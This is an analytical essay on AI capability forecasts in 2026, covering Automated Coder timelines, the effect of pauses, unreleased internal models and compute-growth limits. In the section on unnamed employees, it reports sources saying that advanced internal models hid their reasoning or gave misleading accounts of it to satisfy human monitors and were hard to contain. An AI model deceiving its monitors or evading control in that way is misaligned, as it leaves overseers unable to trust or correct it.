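The August update made every forecast conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". It also introduced a simple way to calculate when an Automated Coder would arrive, which doesn't account for a pause. The calculation uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expected an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months and gives May 2028. With the doubling time of about 3.5 months that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

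Brendan Halstead, who also worked on the update, was more cautious. The group's full model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60% to allow for technical problems the model might have missed, such as AI systems whose judgement or reliability lags behind their coding. He still assumed that nobody slows development.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed both their dates and their main milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of reaching it in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to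 it existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody acts to slow progress, and says that pacing or a pause would lengthen the timelines.

The *International AI Safety Report* from February leaves the question open. Its summary gives no median forecast, and its examples of what might slow progress before 2030 are shortages of data and energy, not deliberate limits.

| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate | Pauses and regulation |
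|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | May 2028 from Kokotajlo's simple calculation; Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 | Assumed away |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Assumed away if deliberate and substantial |
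| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Below 50% for 2027; something close to it expected by the end of 2028 | Assumed away for the 2028 estimate; unstated for 2027 |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | General capability up to 2030 | No median; slower, steady or faster progress all plausible | Unstated |

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, members are normally asked to forecast what will actually happen. Those who expect a long pause choose a later date, so the site's median reflects the delays that members consider likely. Forecasts from expert panels, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, also include expected delays unless the question sets a condition. Readers usually can't remove this allowance for delay, because forecasters give a single date without saying how much time they added for politics.

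### How a possible delay changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster's median date for a milestone is 2029 without intervention, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of an intervention that delays it by three years. If F(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives by year t without intervention, her overall chance that it arrives by then is 0.7 × F(t) + 0.3 × F(t − 3). The first row below contains assumed values for F, and the second applies the formula.

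| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nothing intervenes | 15% | 35% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| With a 30% chance of a three-year delay | 10.5% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 53.5% | 66.5% | 79.5% | 91% |

The first row passes 50% in 2029 and the second in 2030, so the possible delay moves her median one year later. It moves the mean, or average date, 0.9 years later, which is 30% of three years. The mean would move by that amount whatever the numbers in the first row, but the change in the median depends on them. If she had been certain of 2029, the median would not have moved at all, because the milestone would still have a 70% chance of arriving that year.

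She could truthfully publish either date. If she published 2029 as her forecast for unimpeded progress and a colleague published 2030 as his forecast of what will happen, they would seem to disagree, even if both accepted every number in the table. Conversely, someone who thinks the technology will take until 2030 and expects no delay would publish the same date as the colleague, but disagree with him about both the technology and the politics.

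The formula slightly overstates the effect of delays because it applies them even to the earliest arrival dates. A slowdown that begins in 2029 can't affect a milestone that developers reached in 2028. The sooner someone expects a milestone, the less time there is for anyone to delay it.

The AI Futures Project's November post, which gives a forecast of 2027, also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The forecasters expect rapid progress if nobody intervenes, but their date doesn't include an estimate of how likely intervention is. It therefore supports the steady path only for readers who already think a serious slowdown is unlikely.

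### What a trend in released models can't show

Outsiders can plot only the scores available to them. If a developer built far better models but released an older one every few months, the public trend could stay straight while the best existing models improved much faster.

METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that something like this may be happening. According to The Indian Express, METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased models. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that this explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included.

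The finding surprised forecasters who had relied mostly on public information. In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, he and his colleagues said it was likely to arrive in 2027 and named METR's report as the biggest reason. They read it as showing that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model.

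Supporters of the steady path can reply that Anthropic is only one company and had been behind, and that a company catching up can improve much faster than the frontier. Between early August 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's best public score in Epoch's data rose from 144.4 to 162.5, or about 21 points a year. The overall record rose from 150 to the same 162.5, or about 15 points a year. But Anthropic held the record by June and finished training the three unreleased models after that, so catching up explains its recent progress less well. If those models kept up the doubled pace, they probably raised the existing frontier as well.

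METR's estimate is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the document Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it added newer unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval. METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. On the other hand, METR says it could be underestimating future progress if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't settle the question.

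Evidence from everyday work at OpenAI gives the steady path some support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents thus failed more than half the time at tasks of a few hours, whereas months earlier METR had put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at roughly 16 hours on its test suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict.

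Naam's argument is a stronger objection to the level of the forecasts than to their pace. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. That is compatible with METR's public trend of doubling about every four months, and the figures are too coarse to rule out a faster trend.

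## The view that the public sees a shrinking part of what exists

METR's findings at Anthropic fit a prediction that two policy researchers, Acharya and Delaney, had published more than a year earlier in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They wrote it three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, when the company already had another model that could win a gold medal at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months. They thought the gap between internal and public models could widen, and that companies might never release some important systems. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, uses the term "undisclosed models" for newly trained models that only a company's staff know about and can use.

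For selective exposure to be right, the hidden part of what exists has to grow. Unreleased models alone don't support this forecast, because every developer finishes a model before releasing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023, longer than most of the delays of 2026. Suppose the existing frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year while the release lag grows from three months to six. The best public model would trail by 3.5 points at the start of the year and by 7 at the end, so its score would rise by only 10.5 points.

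### Why a developer might keep its best model

A developer whose model can do part of its researchers' work has a reason to keep that model in-house. It can use the model to build the next one sooner, which may speed up research further, without giving rivals the same help by selling access. Acharya and Delaney expect this incentive to strengthen as models approach human level at technical work. A mild version of keeping a model in-house already existed in 2025, when Google's engineers used Gemini for Google, an internal coding assistant that Google had trained on its own private data.

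The same chips can serve customers or run experiments. One researcher in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. On those figures, selling the computing to customers would be the better use only if they paid more than ten times its cost. The figures are only illustrative, and the advantage can't hold for every chip, because a company has a limited number of experiments worth running and needs customers' money to buy next year's chips.

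Release also makes a model easier to copy. A rival can collect large numbers of its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Developers can also distil their own models. Another interviewee expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into smaller ones that cost less to serve. SemiAnalysis gave a similar account of Claude 3.5 Opus. The public would then get some of the large model's ability without using the model itself.

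Releasing a model with dangerous skills takes more work, and the outcome is less certain. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards before it launched Fable 5, and the government still cut off access three days after the launch. A model that only staff use doesn't need classifiers to stop malicious customers and is subject to few legal duties.

These pressures all grow as models become more capable, but customers will also pay more for those models, as Lifland and his colleagues estimated. Selective exposure therefore depends on a model's value inside the company growing faster than its market value. Outsiders can't easily measure either value.

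The forecast also assumes that a developer can safely use a model it withholds from the public. Its staff can carry on using a model withheld because rivals or criminals would exploit it, but if the model is withheld because it exceeds its permissions, they face the same problem as the public would. During OpenAI's September pause, for example, its own staff lost the use of its most capable models. Problems like that hold back progress in the most capable models that exist, as well as in those the public can use.

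### What AI researchers expected

Field and his colleagues invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Twenty of the interviewees gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The interviewees generally took "internal" to mean withheld from the public, but not necessarily from the government.

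| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Kept internal | Access would help competitors | 12 |
| Kept internal | Scarce computing power is worth more in research | 10 |
| Kept internal | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Released | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Released | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Released | Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
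| Released | Customers in other fields would find valuable uses | 4 |
| Released | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

Many interviewees raised arguments on both sides, so the counts don't show how persuasive each argument was. A start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy because the companies had to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since raised a record $81 billion by going public. That money makes it easier for Anthropic to go without some sales for a while, although its shareholders will also expect growth.

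A researcher at a leading AI company made a different argument for release, which is that AI companies know far less about medicine, law or engineering than their customers do, so they gain more by selling to those fields than by trying to automate them alone. This is a good reason to sell a general-purpose model, but it applies less to a model whose main advantage is in AI research, where the developer is already the expert.

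The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. The sample was not random, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations. The first author alone devised the categories of argument, and Claude helped sort the interviewees' overall positions. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, but the figure in the results is ten, and Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. All the interviews took place before the restrictions of 2026.

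### Anthropic's Model 2

The best-documented case of a stronger model that its developer did not plan to release is Anthropic's "Model 2". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company disclosed the model in a risk report on 14 August 2026 and described it as more capable than Mythos 5. The risk report covered events up to 15 July, so Anthropic had the model at least 30 days before the public heard of it.

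Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* adds that Anthropic's staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, longer agentic tasks and generating data. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but the jump was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. He calls this a big jump, but Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below its predecessor, so a difference of a few points may not mean much. Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models, which made it less confident in its assessment than before.

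Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Zvi suggests that Anthropic might instead have withheld the model because it was specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Only the last two reasons would make Model 2 a good example of selective exposure.

A model can also stay unreleased while much of its ability reaches the public. Anthropic used Model 2 to generate data, and a developer can train later models on such data. Since August, Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 and several other models. Forecasters should therefore measure how long public models take to match an unreleased one, as well as whether the unreleased one ever goes on sale.

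### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematical proofs are rare evidence of what unreleased models can do, because outsiders can check a proof without using the model that produced it. Four announcements came between August and November 2026.

| Month | Result | Who reported that the model was unreleased | State of checking in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | A better lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | Outside mathematicians had praised the work |
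| September | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Many people found it credible; no formal recognition |
| October | Hundreds of solutions to open problems | Mills | Confirmation could still take some time |
| November | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Mills | Several independent programs had accepted it |

The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had shown that this is true of at least 67.2% of the zeros outside those exceptions, up from the previous bound of 41.6%.

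Claude had been trying to prove the full hypothesis. In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Howlett reports that it tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of Claude to check its work. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Howlett that the result seemed to provide the new idea this smaller problem needed, but he saw no way for the approach to reach the full hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would allow exceptions, as long as they made up a vanishing share of the infinitely many zeros.

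OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its best product, on 3 September. On 8 September, it credited a more powerful, unreleased model with a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

This result is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because a correct proof could depend a good deal on spending and earlier human ideas. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 AI agents, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had reached the answer by the same route that he and Levent Alpöge had been following with the help of Codex and Claude. Others accused OpenAI of using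 unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

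The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the library's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the work on his own computer.

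Mathematicians still have to understand the argument, and the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and at least two more years of scrutiny before it awards the prize. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that Maynard is "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof.

The checks show that the theorem is true, but not which model helped prove it. Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes, and Anthropic declined to comment. Mills reported that it was an unreleased research version. Most of what is known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge, who said he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

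All four announcements have a selection problem. Developers and their staff publish successes, and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed or what they cost. A checked proof shows that a model can sometimes reach a certain level with enough help and computing power, but not how often it would do so or how it would perform on the ordinary tasks that most benchmarks contain.

### What unnamed employees say

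The Axios report of 24 November makes the broadest claim about hidden progress. Mills's sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. But Mills writes that the internal models had not yet reached the point of surpassing human intellect in virtually every field.

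Some of the sources also said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. They said the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

Two dozen sources are a lot, but readers can't judge what each had seen. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and others feared that executives would put profit before safety. People with those views might stress how powerful the models are, though they may also hold those views because of what they have seen. The phrase "far more powerful" comes with no benchmark score or date.

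The companies' spokespeople confirmed less. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither said how large the gap is between unreleased and public models. METR's investigation is the better evidence that Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones, because METR is a named outside organisation and examined the company directly. For OpenAI, the public evidence is mostly the company's own announcements about mathematics.

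### Late in every field, or missing in some

If public access is only delayed, the public eventually gets everything that developers have, and someone who knows the lag can estimate the existing frontier by shifting the public trend earlier by that amount. If developers release some abilities on time but keep others for themselves or vetted users, no single lag describes the gap between what the public sees and what exists.

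Access to Anthropic's current models is partial in this sense. Office workers got the general abilities of its November model immediately through Fable 5.2, while unvetted security researchers have no date for access to the cyber skills reserved for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI similarly divides its customers with GPT-6 Cyber.

A public model could fall far behind in one restricted field while keeping to the ECI trend, so the gap could easily go unnoticed in an overall index. If testers used a version without the filters, the score might be accurate for the underlying model and still overstate what the public can do with it.

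Scientific announcements can also blur the difference. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes two experiments. In one, Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. In the other, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on an analytical chemistry task. Opus 5 is generally available, so any customer can try something similar. Whether a customer could repeat the protein work depends on which version of Claude did it and on how its biology safeguards treat the requests.

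Partial exposure is also less hidden than complete secrecy, because some outsiders can compare the restricted model with public ones. The organisations that used Mythos Preview could do this, but nobody outside the developer can do it for an AI research model that is only used internally. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for partial exposure in cybersecurity and biology, where developers openly sell separate versions. There is less evidence that they are permanently withholding general research ability.

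### Is withholding a form of publicity?

A company may benefit from describing a model as too powerful to release, because the description can impress investors and customers and few outsiders can test it. Anthropic's stock market listing in November gives sceptics a reason to distrust its claims.

However, the two November examples don't fit a simple publicity campaign. Alpöge had his proof on the Sunday before the listing, asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, and waited until the day after the shares began trading. Anthropic may have been cautious for legal reasons, but a company that mainly wanted attention for its share sale would have preferred to announce the proof before trading began. Mills's sources criticised their own employers. Model 2 fits that explanation even less well, since Anthropic described a modest improvement deep in a long report about risks.

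Mythos Preview is a harder case. The public learned of it through a data leak in March, before Anthropic was ready to launch. Fortune (2026) reported that a leaked draft web page already proposed a cautious release, starting with a small group of users. Anthropic called the model a "step change". So the company had planned both to restrict the model and to publicise it before the leak.

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a model's "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic also said that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It had produced 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in Firefox, compared with two by the company's previous flagship. Schneier, a security expert, objected in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* that the public had seen only the successes.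 Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but did not report how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. A tool with thousands of false alarms would still need many skilled people. Schneier nevertheless thought the company was trying to act responsibly.

Later evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview was a real improvement. METR estimated a longer time horizon for it than for Opus 4.6, although both estimates are very uncertain. Fable 5, the comparable public model, set a record on the ECI in June, but it was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By then, the step change was therefore much larger for Anthropic than for the field as a whole. Anthropic's lead may have been bigger in April, since rivals had two months to catch up.

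The claim that the cyber skills of Anthropic's model were exceptional is weaker. Schneier reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Aisle knew there was something to find, though, so its work doesn't prove that those models could have done the original search. OpenAI also announced its own restricted cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, within about a week.

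Anthropic's emphasis changed when it had a model to defend. In April it restricted Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding flaws. In June, after the government had shut off Fable 5, it argued that many less capable models could find the flaws in question. Both claims can be true, because the June dispute was about a few particular flaws, not the hardest ones Mythos Preview had found. But each time the company chose the comparison that supported its decision, and outsiders had little basis for choosing a different one without a false-alarm rate or a broad test against rival models.

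## The view that compute, money and power will slow all developers

The steady path and selective exposure both depend on developers continuing to find the chips, money and electricity to train better models. So far they have. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power (compute) used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Each increase costs more and needs larger buildings and more electricity, so compute can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely. Forecasters disagree about when its growth will slow and how much that would slow AI progress.

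### From compute growth to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially at almost the same rate. Their model connects the two. It begins with

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is training compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as methods improve. If A doubles, a developer needs half the compute for the same result. The function F converts effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon.

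Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A improves over time t, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute a developer uses for experiments. λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

Now write g for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, with a subscript for the quantity that is growing. The first equation implies

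g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Dividing the second equation by A shows that A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio holds steady only when λ × g_E equals β × g_A, so algorithmic progress settles at

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Compute is growing so fast that A gets close to this rate within months. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, E + C, they both grow at the same rate as the total, which gives

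g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_(E+C)

As long as γ, λ and β don't change, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. To forecast the horizon's growth, Whitfill and his colleagues multiply future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

The argument then depends on γ staying constant as models get larger. The three researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models that each come in several sizes built with the same methods. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% when they also adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, which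 could mean that returns weaken with scale, but two model families aren't much evidence either way.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. These projections show growth slowing from about 2028. As a result, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth has slowed.

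The model rules out software-only acceleration by assumption. In the second equation, only compute for experiments improves algorithms, so a million AI researchers with no extra chips would add nothing. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption. Their forecast therefore can't count as evidence against such an acceleration, since it applies only if none occurs. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

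### If compute growth halves

Suppose models have a 50% horizon of 40 working hours on 1 December 2026, and the horizon doubles every four months. The starting point is close to the work week The Information reportedly gave for recent models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the 50% horizon, implies that a month is about 167 working hours.

Growth rates here are measured on a log scale, so if growth halved, compute that had quadrupled every year would only double. The horizon's doubling time would rise from four months to eight. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 167 hours takes log₂(167/40), or about 2.06, doublings, which is just over 8 months at the old pace and 16.5 months at the new one. Going from 40 hours to 2,000, the length of a year-long task, takes 5.64 doublings.

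| Task length | Compute growth unchanged | Halves on 1 December 2026 | Halves on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | August 2027 | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| One year | October 2028 | September 2030 | August 2029 |

If compute growth slows only in 2028, as in OpenAI's old plan, the slowdown will come too late to delay the one-month milestone. The four-year delay in the published forecast came from combining that plan with a seven-month doubling time.

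The shorter doubling time is also a problem for the model itself. A drop from seven months to four means the horizon's growth rate rose by 75%. If that rate is proportional to compute growth, OpenAI's compute growth would have had to rise from about 3.3-fold a year to eightfold. According to Epoch AI, the company's data centre capacity, measured in electrical power, grew threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, but at the historical improvement of about 1.35-fold a year, they would raise compute growth to only about fourfold a year.

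OpenAI might have shifted compute from experiments to training, which has recently used only about a tenth of the total. That would speed up progress for a while even if total compute didn't grow. Better training methods might also have helped more than the model allows for. In either case, total compute was not the only thing that determined the rate of progress in 2025 and 2026. Even with no slowdown, the old trend put a one-week horizon in late 2027 or 2028, but AI may already have reached it.

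### Why larger clusters take longer to build

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, 2025) argues for a slowdown without assuming any particular link between compute and capability. Investors don't know what a much larger AI system will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and check the returns after each one. Larger projects have longer lead times, meaning the wait between planning a project and deploying the model it produces, so investors have to wait longer before they can judge whether to pay for the next step.

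| What limits the project | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

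Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in September 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. But each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times, which would move the date to about 2035.

The delays add up to about five years over five rounds of investment, even though going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two tenfold steps. This is because each round is delayed more than the last. Growth of 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so the first round takes an extra third of a year, the second an extra two-thirds, and so on.

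The result is quite sensitive to how much each tenfold increase adds to lead times. Edelman and Ho say it might add only four months, which would remove most of the five years. Companies can also build faster. Colossus, the first large data centre built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), took 122 days, whereas a project of its size usually takes one to two years. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, and a developer can keep increasing the size of its largest training runs for another year or two by giving them a greater share of that compute.

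### Spending, chips and power in 2026

The leading companies' 2026 spending plans show no slowdown yet. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth would fall from threefold to 2.5-fold a year. If computing power grew in step with electrical power, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 4.8 months under the proportional model, a change that would be hard to see in METR's data.

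These figures make an early slowdown less likely. The lead-time argument could still be right, because the data centres that opened in 2026 came from decisions made a year or more earlier.

The companies that build most of the data centres are increasing their budgets more slowly than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their combined capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. The total is growing by roughly half each year rather than tripling. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the total partly by taking a larger share of it.

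*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) had predicted something similar in April 2025. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, and the leading company's to grow 3.4-fold because its share would also rise by half each year. By then, he thought, the largest two or three developers might each have 15–20% of the world's AI compute. If a company with 20% kept raising its share by half each year, it would have all of the world's AI compute in four years, and after that its compute could grow only as fast as the total.

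Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and Epoch AI points out that they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which hadn't yet appeared in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July. Supply can also be uneven from quarter to quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

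Dean expected the tightest limits on chip production until 2027 to be high-speed memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. After 2027, he expected the supply of silicon wafers to become the tightest limit, and growth in chip production to drop from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If each chip kept improving by 1.35-fold a year, the supply of new computing power would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. For a company whose share of this supply had stopped rising, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about six months if everything else stayed in proportion.

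Power is more a local problem than a national one. Dean forecasts that AI in the United States will need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, or about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. The difficulty is getting a gigawatt or more to a single site, because large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the electrical capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing power at the largest site doubled faster, about every seven months, because the chips became more efficient.

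In posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no data centre will have much more capacity than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that record capacity will return to its trend by early 2028. Developers can partly get around this limit by training a model at several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

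Local opposition led developers and their partners to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, The Economist reported. Even if all $85 billion had fallen in 2026, it would be about a seventh of the year's spending at the first quarter's rate. Cancellations would matter more if they became common in the few places that have spare power.

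Apart from construction, growth in training compute is limited by how long developers are willing to run their chips. Longer runs account for about a third of past growth, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. At the current trend, the largest runs would last a year by about 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Few developers would want to train for longer than that, because better chips and methods would arrive before the run finished.

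Some forecasters expect these limits to arrive close together. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the six years of growth since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Wafer supply, the length of training runs and the share any one company can take all suggest a slowdown in roughly the same period. The 2026 data give much less reason to expect a slowdown in 2027.

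### How much better algorithms could make up

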